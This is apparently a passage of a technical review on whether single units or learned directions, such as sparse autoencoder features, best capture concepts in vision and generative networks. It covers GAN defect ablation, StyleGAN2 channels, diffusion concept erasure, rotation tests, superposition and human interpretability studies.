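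Bau and colleagues also tried to find the units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed the FID of that group. Half of the 20 units with the worst FID were also on the hand-picked list. Ablating the automatically chosen 20 lowered the FID to 27.6, almost as far as ablating the hand-picked set did. Ablating all 30 units on the two lists lowered it only slightly more, to 26.1. These results fit the idea that many units contribute to the same defect.

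In an independent follow-up, *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) tested the automatic method on more generators. They used Progressive GANs for churches, faces and bedrooms, and collected 1,000 defective images from each. They compared the method with their own, which trains a classifier to recognise defective images, uses a heatmap to locate the defect, and scores each unit by its overlap with that region. They also tried a version of their method that weakens the selected units over several successive layers instead of ablating units in only one layer.

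| Intervention on defective images | FID, churches | FID, faces | FID, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap the defects | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| The same, spread over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |

The original automatic method improved churches and bedrooms but produced worse faces than random ablation did. A unit does not necessarily cause flaws just because the images that activate it most have a poor FID. For example, one of the five units with the worst FID in the church generator had natural-looking images. Their FID might be poor only because they all show one kind of church and so differ from the average photograph.

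Ablating random units did harm in all three generators but had no effect in *GAN Dissection*. The number of units ablated may explain the difference, since Tousi and colleagues give a fifth of a layer as their standard setting, far more than the 20 units out of 512 in *GAN Dissection*.

They also found several units behind each type of defect. Neither method's top 20 included all the units for one texture error, so the error remained, but ablating 15 hand-picked units removed it. They could not match some other units to any single concept. Ablating more units shrank a stain in one picture but also degraded the trees and the church. Even the best version had side effects, such as deleting people's glasses along with the defect. People judged 500 of the corrected images from each generator and accepted about half as normal.

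### One control per channel in StyleGAN2

In Progressive GAN, researchers have to override a unit's activation to control it. StyleGAN2, a later generator, has an adjustable number for every channel built into its design. It first converts the random vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$ of 512 numbers. Each layer then uses $w$ to compute one *style parameter* per channel, which determines how strongly that channel's activations vary. Changing a style parameter affects its channel across the entire image, whereas the interventions on doors were made at particular positions.

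In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how well these parameters separate the visible attributes of a face. They generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to detect attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick. They scored each set of numbers, out of a maximum of 1, for *disentanglement* (each number captures at most one attribute) and *completeness* (at most one number controls each attribute). The random vector $z$ scored 0.31 for disentanglement and 0.21 for completeness, the intermediate vector $w$ scored 0.54 and 0.57, and the style parameters scored 0.75 and 0.87.

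To find channels with a local effect, Wu and colleagues computed which pixels would change if they altered a style parameter slightly, and compared those pixels with regions marked by a segmentation network. A channel counted as local if the same region was the most affected in most of 1,000 images, and at least twice as often as any other region. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels for feature maps (30.9%) were local, compared with 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. Some local channels have very specific effects. For example, four channels that act on the ear separately control whether it is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. But local effects aren't always meaningful. Of the ten most local channels for each region of the face, Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten controlled something a person would recognise.

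They also searched in the other direction, from attributes to channels. For each of 26 attributes, they collected 1,000 faces that clearly showed it, ranked the channels by how consistently their values differed from the average face, and inspected the top 30. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own. Grey hair, black hair and gender each had exactly one. The other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had none. This is unsurprising for an attribute like "young", which involves skin, hair and face shape together.

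Attributes that have a channel can be changed with few side effects. Wu and colleagues compared their channels with two methods that use directions. GANSpace finds directions along which the generator's internal values vary most, and InterFaceGAN fits a direction to roughly 10,000 examples with an attribute and 10,000 without it. Wu and colleagues used each method to change gender, grey hair or lipstick by the same amount, as measured by a classifier, and recorded how much the other attributes changed. The single channels had the smallest side effects for all three attributes. With GANSpace, for instance, adding grey hair also aged the face.

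This is the best evidence that one channel can be a better control than a direction, but it covers only three attributes, all of which have a channel of their own. The comparison also changes both the type of control and the space it acts in. InterFaceGAN's directions lie in the space of $w$, where any change affects all the layers, while a single style parameter affects one channel of one layer. A direction fitted among the style parameters might do as well as the single channel or better, and it could control attributes such as "young" that no channel controls alone. Wu and colleagues propose looking next for directions over several style channels.

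### Editing concepts in diffusion models

In the most direct comparison so far, learned directions gave cleaner control of diffusion models than single neurons did. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, which turns a text prompt into an image in one to four steps. They trained sparse autoencoders on what four of the model's blocks add to its activations, using images from 1.5 million prompts. Each autoencoder learned 5,120 directions, called features. A user can add a feature to part of an image as the model generates it, much as the earlier program let users paint with GAN units.

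For the comparison, the researchers ran the model twice with the same random noise and prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They transferred activations from the animal's region in one run to the corresponding region in the other, then measured how much the image changed from the original and how well it fitted the other prompt. They did this with the features, individual neurons, and the complete difference in activations, a method called *steering*. They tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each.

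For the same amount of change to the image, the features brought it closer to the new prompt than neurons or steering did in eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere. Neurons were still useful, and steering, which needs no dictionary, was highly effective. The comparison with neurons is also not quite equal, because the 51,200 neurons per block come from ten layers inside it, while the features describe the block's combined output, including the contribution of its attention layers. Some of the features' advantage could therefore come from where the researchers intervened.

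Much recent work on editing diffusion models aims to remove a concept, such as an artist's style or nudity. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) shows why ablating neurons is often not enough. It identified 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" and 14 for "dog" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Zeroing the Van Gogh neurons removed the painter's style but also altered unrelated pictures, including those for the prompt "Realistic Man", so these neurons did more than their label suggests. The model could still draw dogs after the dog neurons were zeroed, so other neurons must draw them too.

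*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) attributes such side effects to neurons that each carry several concepts, and selects features from a sparse autoencoder instead. It notes that existing removal methods often reduce image quality, but this is only weak evidence against selecting neurons, because just one of its three example methods does so. The others change the model's weights globally or edit how the prompt enters the image.

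A small experiment suggests another reason why neurons are hard to treat separately. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) altered the weights through which the prompt influences the image and compared the resulting pictures of cats. Halving all the weights changed almost nothing. Rotating all the neurons' weight vectors slightly, by the same rotation, changed what the "cat" looked like, and rotating each vector independently damaged the whole picture. A neuron's contribution here depends on the angles between its weight vector and the others, not just on its strength. However, the experiment used only one concept, and halving a weight is much milder than setting it to zero.

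Researchers have not agreed on which parts of a model to edit. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reviews methods that remove individual weights, switch off neurons during the early steps of generation, retrain whole blocks, or select features or larger subspaces of activations.

Some newer methods choose the concepts before they train the dictionary. *CASL* (2026) uses labelled examples to align the items of a sparse autoencoder with named attributes, and *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) reserves a separate group of items for each concept from the start. The second paper reports targeted edits but does not claim to match the best editing methods. Because labels determine in advance what these items stand for, a successful edit is not evidence that the model had formed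 such items by itself, as the church generator did with its tree units.

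## Whether single units are better places to look than other directions

A unit can match a concept and affect the network's output even if other directions in its layer do both at least as well. The whole-layer hypothesis is that most directions match concepts, and the alternative is that such directions are rare and training aligns them with single units.

### Random directions with consistent top images

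Szegedy and colleagues argued for the whole-layer hypothesis, that the information lies in the whole space of activations. They found the held-out images that most strongly activated a single unit, and those with the largest $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$ for a random direction $v$. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a diagonal stroke, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet too, the top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units.

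This evidence is weak because it consists of a few top images judged by eye. Digits are also an easy case because a good digit classifier places pictures of the same digit close together in its later layers. The pictures farthest along almost any direction will therefore tend to show the same digit and share its strokes. One of the published rows for a random direction consists entirely of 2s. Even with photographs, top images don't show how the layer behaves on other inputs, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged.

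### The rotation test

In the original network dissection paper, Bau and colleagues compared units with random directions by scoring both over a whole dataset. They rotated the axes of a layer and labelled each new axis as they would a unit.

Suppose a layer has only two units, with activation $t$ for trees and $d$ for doors. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

$$u_1 = \frac{t+d}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{d-t}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

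The mixture $u_1$ responds equally to trees and doors, while $u_2$ rises for doors and falls for trees. The rotation loses no information, because

$$t = \frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The next layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can undo the rotation with different weights. If it computed $w_t t + w_d d$ before the rotation, it gets the same result by giving $u_1$ the weight $(w_t+w_d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2$ the weight $(w_d-w_t)/\sqrt{2}$.

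With two units, $u_2$ would still count as a door detector, since its highest values come from doors. A random rotation of 256 units mixes them much more thoroughly, because each new axis combines all 256 with a typical weight of about 1/16. The other 255 units can then easily outweigh the tree unit's contribution.

Bau and colleagues applied such a rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of different concepts that units matched fell by 80%. If most directions matched concepts, the rotation would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on the 365 scene types and one on ImageNet. The number of concepts fell in both, but more in the scene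 network, which had started with more detectors.

The count includes only concepts whose best IoU is above the cut-off of 0.04, so a concept whose best score fell from 0.045 to 0.039 would drop out. The loss of 80% of the concepts therefore doesn't show how much worse the best matches became. But Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated axis, and for most of the five, the unit had both the higher IoU and the more convincing top images. For heads, the rotated axis had very consistent top images but a lower IoU over the whole dataset. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images, so they could not have detected this difference in IoU.

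The rotation barely affected how useful the layer was for classification. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, froze its convolutional layers and retrained its fully connected layers from new starting weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore classify scenes about equally well whether or not single units in that layer match concepts.

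These results are good evidence against the idea that any direction is as meaningful as a unit, at least in AlexNet. They don't show that units are the best directions, because random directions are a weak comparison. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction is typically within about four degrees of perpendicular to any given direction. If some combination of ten units gave a direction that represented trees very well, a random rotation would almost never produce an axis close to it.

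### Combinations fitted to a concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for good directions deliberately. They studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and, for each concept, learned one weight $w_k$ for every unit $k$ in a layer. To mark where the concept appears, they combined the units' thresholded maps:

$$M(x,p) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[a_k(x,p) > t_k]\Big).$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the unit exceeds its threshold $t_k$ at that position and 0 otherwise. The function $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the combination marks every position where the result exceeds one half. As in network dissection, Fong and Vedaldi set each threshold so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of positions. They also trained classifiers on the units' average activations to predict whether an image contains the concept.

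They then compared each combination with a single unit on images not used for fitting. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the concept's region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Decide whether the image contains the concept | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

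Many of the exceptions seem to result from too little data. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did worse than the single unit on the second task for 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training examples. On the first task, the exceptions were mostly rare concepts or objects that cover less than 1% of an image.

The number of units needed varied with the concept and the task. In the last convolutional layer, performance at detecting whether a concept was present stopped improving at about 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Marking the regions where a concept appeared took about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

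Combinations may help by separating classes that a single unit groups together. One of the network's units appears to respond to the torsos of farm animals and marks sheep, horses and cows. Other units could supply the features that distinguish a sheep from a horse. A combination can also cover pictures that a single unit misses. The best dog unit had an IoU of zero on many pictures of dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold. When Fong and Vedaldi sampled pictures from across the range of scores, the combinations marked dogs and airplanes sensibly even in most of the low-scoring pictures, while the single units did so only in the higher-scoring ones.

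The comparison on regions is lenient because both the fitting and the scoring used only images that contain the concept, so a "dog" combination that also marked sheep in other pictures would not score lower. But single units had the same advantage, and the second task does include images without the concept. A more basic limitation is that Fong and Vedaldi used labels to find the weights. Their results therefore show that a combination of units contains more information about dogs than the best single unit does, but not that later layers use it.

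Net2Vec also helps to explain why single units looked so promising. For 82% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer, units with a higher IoU received significantly larger weights in the fitted combination. A unit that detects dogs well is therefore usually an important part of a combination that detects them better. Networks trained without human labels have few object units, but the ones Fong and Vedaldi tested had apparently learned more about Broden's concepts than their single units suggested, and had spread that information over more units. In these self-supervised networks, combinations did five to six times as well as single units, compared with two to four times in supervised ones.

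Wu and colleagues got cleaner edits from single StyleGAN2 channels than from directions in a different space, so their result doesn't contradict Net2Vec.

### Why training might favour single units

The usual explanation for the alignment is that a network's nonlinearities act on each unit separately. In AlexNet, the nonlinearity sets negative values to zero. The retrained layers could compensate for the rotation because it came after this step. A rotation before the nonlinearity would change what the network computes.

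Suppose the tree unit has the value 1 before this step and the door unit has the value −1. The step sets negative values to zero, leaving 1 and 0, so the tree signal survives. If a 45-degree rotation comes first, the two values become 0 and −1.41, and the step sets both to zero. No choice of weights in the next layer can then recover the tree signal. The network therefore can't replace its units with arbitrary mixtures of them, and it matters during training which units carry which quantities.

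In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested this explanation by applying the nonlinearity along directions other than the units. Bird trained small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, on handwritten digits or small photographs. One had a layer of 24 units and applied its nonlinearity along 48 other directions. To see where the activations lay, Bird rotated a narrow cone through the activation space and recorded the share of images whose activations fell inside it.

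After training, the activations clustered around the directions of the nonlinearity or directly opposite them, and showed no tendency to cluster around the units. The untrained network had no such clusters. Bird also removed the nonlinearity just before the measured layer, so the clusters must have come from the learned weights rather than from the nonlinearity acting directly on the activations. This is direct evidence that the choice of nonlinearity can cause alignment. However, these networks are tiny, and a cluster of activations along an axis need not correspond to a concept.

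The explanation applies to hidden units inside a transformer block that each pass through a nonlinearity, but not to the residual stream, the list of numbers to which each block adds its output. Later blocks take weighted sums of these numbers as input, and no nonlinearity acts on the numbers individually. If one rotated the entire stream and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, the network would compute the same thing, apart from complications caused by normalization. So the explanation gives no reason to expect concepts to align with single numbers in the stream.

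Bird lists initialization, normalization, regularization and the training algorithm as other things that could still make some of the stream's axes special, and notes that their relative importance is unclear.

### The effect of batch normalization

AlexNet had far fewer concept detectors when Zhou and colleagues trained it with batch normalization. They conjectured that batch normalization's rescaling "whitens" the activations, evening out differences in scale, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. This would affect the units much as a random rotation does.

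The conjecture is plausible but incomplete. Batch normalization treats each unit separately and leaves the nonlinearity in place, so if the nonlinearity makes units special, they should remain special. Equalizing the units' scales may weaken the alignment without removing its cause. One could test the conjecture by randomly rotating the normalized AlexNet's representation, which should remove few detectors if training had already mixed the axes.

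Results from other architectures are mixed. ResNet and DenseNet, which use batch normalization throughout, had the largest numbers of unique detectors among the architectures Zhou and colleagues compared, so batch normalization doesn't prevent concept units from forming. But their last convolutional layers also have many more units than AlexNet's. VGG, which in its original form has no batch normalization, had the largest number of unique detectors relative to the size of its layer. These networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of batch normalization.

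### Whether separately trained networks share axes

If training favours particular axes, two networks trained from different starting weights should end up with similar units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tests this prediction against the possibility that networks learn similar activation spaces with arbitrarily rotated axes. The method matches the units of two networks as closely as possible, splitting a unit's match among several partners if the layers differ in size. It then gradually rotates the axes and measures the similarity again. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them should not systematically change the similarity.

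*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference abstract by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), reports that axes were consistent between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. It also reports that these axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons. These findings support the idea of special axes but do not establish that each axis corresponds to a nameable concept.

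In another abstract, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 networks to classify small photographs while pushing one layer's activations either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

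The experiment is less decisive than it sounds because its measure of alignment depends on the information in the whole layer as well as on the individual units. Pushing a network away from a successful reference could therefore both change its axes and make it discard useful information. A better comparison would penalize only the alignment of the axes and preserve the rest of the layer's geometry.

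In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) also give a mathematical argument for shared axes. They consider two networks whose activations can be converted into each other, at two adjacent layers, by a weighted sum plus a constant. A unit that sets negative values to zero has a kink in its output at the inputs where its value crosses zero. The conversion can't straighten or move that kink, so the other network must have a kink at the same inputs. They prove that every unit whose kink matters for the task therefore matches a unit in the other network, up to a change of scale.

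The share of units guaranteed to match depends on how many the task requires. If any network of that design needs at least $m$ such units to solve the task, and the layer has $d$ units, then

$$\text{share of matched units} \ge \frac{m}{d}.$$

If a task needs 200 units, the theorem guarantees a match for 78% of the units in a layer of 256, but only 26% in a layer of 768. The guarantee is weak for networks with many more units than they need. AlexNet may be such a network when its last convolutional layer has 768 units, since it was about as accurate with 256. Dravid and colleagues found that larger vision models share a smaller fraction of their units, which fits this pattern, although the theorem does not predict the rate.

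Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, analyse the effect of extra units in networks with one hidden layer. They study a broad class of changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input. These changes can add, duplicate or rescale what the units compute, or reverse such steps, but they can't rotate the units freely, which supports the idea that units are special. However, a wide network can also contain units that don't affect the output or that cancel one another. As a result, if similarity between images is measured by the activity of all hidden units, two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ almost completely in which images count as similar.

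Comparing units one by one can also make networks seem more different than they are. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two models may contain the same features but distribute them differently over their units. This can happen when a layer stores more features than it has units, so that many features have to share units. Sparse autoencoders try to recover such features as separate directions, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) says the evidence is inconclusive on how interpretable those directions are.

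## Units that respond to unrelated things, and learned features as an alternative

Researchers documented units that respond to several things at once before they explained this as a result of features having to share units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They call units that respond to several unrelated things *polysemantic*.

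### Broad concepts and concepts without a name

Olah and colleagues tested whether the unit responds to two round, shiny things side by side, which a cat's face and the front of a car both have. They used feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the unit's activation as far as possible. The resulting images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a pattern common to all three.

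Some units only look polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to dogs' heads whether they face left or right. The network detects the two orientations along separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them. The images that activate the unit vary a good deal, but they all show one broad concept.

Other units respond to something simple that has no everyday name. Olah and colleagues found units that are active where one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The photographs that activate such a unit can show any objects, and these units puzzled the researchers at first.

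A list of unrelated names is therefore not enough to call a unit polysemantic. Mu and Andreas judged that 31% of the units they sampled fired for at least some unrelated things, but some of those units may respond to a common property that nobody noticed. Polysemantic units can also be missed, because a unit whose strongest images all show cats may respond a little less strongly to cars. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue from theory and a small simulation that slightly moving the cut-off for choosing example images can replace many of them and change what a feature seems to mean.

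Polysemantic units make it hard to follow a network's computation. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

### Three features in two units

InceptionV1 also suggests how such units arise. One unit in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no unit for cars alone, and the car signal goes instead to a number of units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart does not explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues suggest that mixing saves units. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can still distinguish them. They call this mixing *superposition*.

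Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a smaller number of units $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature, $b$ is a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

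Suppose there are three features, cat, car and door, each either absent (0) or present (1), and only two units. Set $b$ to zero and place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{cat} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{car} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad \text{door} = (-1,\ 0).$$

To read out a feature, the model multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results.

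| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Read-out for cat, car, door | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| door | −1 | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the model recovers it perfectly, because the interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. With two features present, both come out at half strength, and with all three present the model recovers nothing.

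The alternative is to give cat and car a unit each and drop the door. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. The squared errors in the table then average $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$ for the shared arrangement. Dropping the door gives an average error of $p(1-p)$, even with the best fixed guess about doors. If each feature occurs in 1% of images, the shared arrangement's error is about 65 times smaller. The two arrangements are equally good at $p = 1/3$, and separate units are better for more common features.

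The models that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved this way. A model with two units and five features stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active, and stored more when they were rarely active. Without the ReLU step, a model never stored more features than it had units. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

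The table also shows what superposition predicts about single units. Unit 1 is equally active for a cat and a car, so its top images would show both. Unit 2 would pass for a cat unit, since its highest values come only from cats. But zeroing it would make cats and cars indistinguishable, because both would leave unit 1 at 0.5 and unit 2 at zero. An ablation would therefore harm the recognition of cars as much as that of cats. (The units in this example can be negative, unlike those in AlexNet.)

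A polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same distinction in its title. For example, the 45-degree rotation that mixed trees with doors made both units respond to both concepts, although each concept could have had its own unit. Superposition can also occur in layers where single units have no special status.

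### How a sparse autoencoder finds its features

If superposition is common, the things to study are directions, and a layer has more of them than it has units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them without labels. The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out. Let $e$ be the list of a layer's activations at one position in an image. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns it into a longer list $z$, and the second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild $e$ from $z$:

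$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constants and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the layer, usually called a *feature*, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's activation. Training makes $\hat{e}$ as close to $e$ as possible while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero, and it does not change the original network. One popular version, the TopK SAE, keeps the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero.

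In the example above, an SAE with three features, one active at a time, could find the directions for cat, car and door. With a fourth, it might add the direction (1, 0), which exactly fits pictures of a cat with a car. If its training images contained no doors, nothing in training would lead it to learn a door feature, even though the network had one. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on its size, how many features may be active at once, and its training images, as well as on the network.

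*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study of six vision transformers by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), used SAEs with ten times as many features as the layer had units (7,680 features for most of the networks). Each SAE allowed 38 features to be active at each position. The researchers trained the SAEs on about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, using all 196 or 256 patches of each one. Four of the networks were general-purpose models such as CLIP, which had learned from other images. The features of such a model therefore reflect two collections of images, and anything CLIP learned that is missing from ImageNet may have no feature.

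These SAEs also rebuilt the activations imperfectly, accounting for 71% to 90% of the variance, depending on the network. Barez and colleagues list other known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and single concepts that split into several features.

People also may not understand the features that an SAE learns. Chiaburu and colleagues note that SAEs are meant to produce more features than units, with nearly perpendicular directions and few features active at a time. A set of features can meet all three conditions without matching any concept a person would recognise.

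### Predicting which image activates a unit

Researchers can test whether people understand a unit well enough to predict its behaviour, instead of asking whether a label fits. Borowski and colleagues introduced such a test in their 2021 paper *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it least, then chose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The main result was that photographs helped people more than synthetic images did.

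In *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues used this test on 80 units from each of nine vision and vision-language networks. They concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with an automatic measure of how similar images look, which agreed reasonably well with people. Using this measure, they traced most of the differences between networks to a minority of very hard-to-interpret units, which they linked to superposition.

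Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the original task. Suppose all the images that activate a unit least show corn, and one of the two new images does too. A participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure the effect, they repeated the test on two of Zimmermann's networks but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images should reveal almost nothing about the unit, yet people scored clearly above 50%, with 60.0% correct for ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 over 1,840 trials.

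In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, ViT-B/32 ranks higher, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The flaw is real, but the reversal is fragile. A common way to correct for guessing is to assume that people know the answer in a share $k$ of trials and otherwise do only as well as the baseline $g$. If their overall accuracy is $a$, then

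$$a = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

This gives about 57% for both networks. The uncertainty in the two baselines alone, about two points each way, is also large compared with a four-point gap. It is safer to conclude that the old test can't rank these two networks. Colin and colleagues measured baselines for only two of the nine networks Zimmermann compared, so we don't know how much the same problem affects the full comparison.

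### Pointing to features in six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that have no wrong option to rule out. They tested SAE features from the last layers of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from category labels. The other four were *foundation models*, which researchers train on large datasets and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text.

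For each of 559 ImageNet pictures, the researchers took the three features that mattered most to how the network classified it. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it is active in them. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

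The score for a click, called *localizability*, compares the heatmap's value there with the rest of the picture. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with values below the picture's average. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on an average spot scores 0.5 and a click on the peak scores 1 (reported as 50 and 100). The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the feature's images (*plausibility*), and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were (*agreement*).

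| Network | Localizability | Plausibility (chance 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the foundation models, scored higher than all four on every measure of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located those features least accurately and agreed least about what the features were. So how clear a feature seems is a poor guide to how well someone understands it.

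The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the supervised networks' lead. Colin and colleagues intend 0.5 to represent chance, but random clicks average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$. If a feature is active in one small spot and 70% of pixels are below the average ($p_\mu = 0.7$), random clicks score only 0.40. The rule thus scores features with small active regions slightly too low, yet networks with more such features tended to score better. The choice of pictures could matter more, because the researchers selected features for their importance in classifying ImageNet pictures, which may favour networks that had learned to assign categories.

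Colin and colleagues report no significant correlation between the scores and how well the networks classify or segment images, and conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated. Six networks are too few to establish that. The correlations with classification were −0.48 for localizability and −0.60 for plausibility, and the correlation between segmentation and plausibility was −0.77. These values are consistent with either a moderate trade-off or no relationship. The study supports the weaker finding from 2023 that more capable networks aren't automatically easier to understand.

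### Units and learned features in the same network

Colin and colleagues tested only SAE features in their main study, so its scores don't show whether such features are clearer than single units. In a pilot, they tested 80 single units of DINOv2, which scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.71 for DINOv2's SAE features in the main study. If both scores are on the same scale, the gap suggests that SAE features may be clearer. But Colin and colleagues don't present the scores as a comparison, and they chose the SAE features for their importance to a classification.

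Few studies have run the same test on units and learned features from one network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did so in a blind test that favoured learned directions. An earlier paper by Colin and others, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), used a test like Borowski's to compare single units with dictionary features in convolutional networks. It found that studying units can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. Colin and colleagues later criticised a similar test, so the baselines in the 2024 paper may have differed between networks too.

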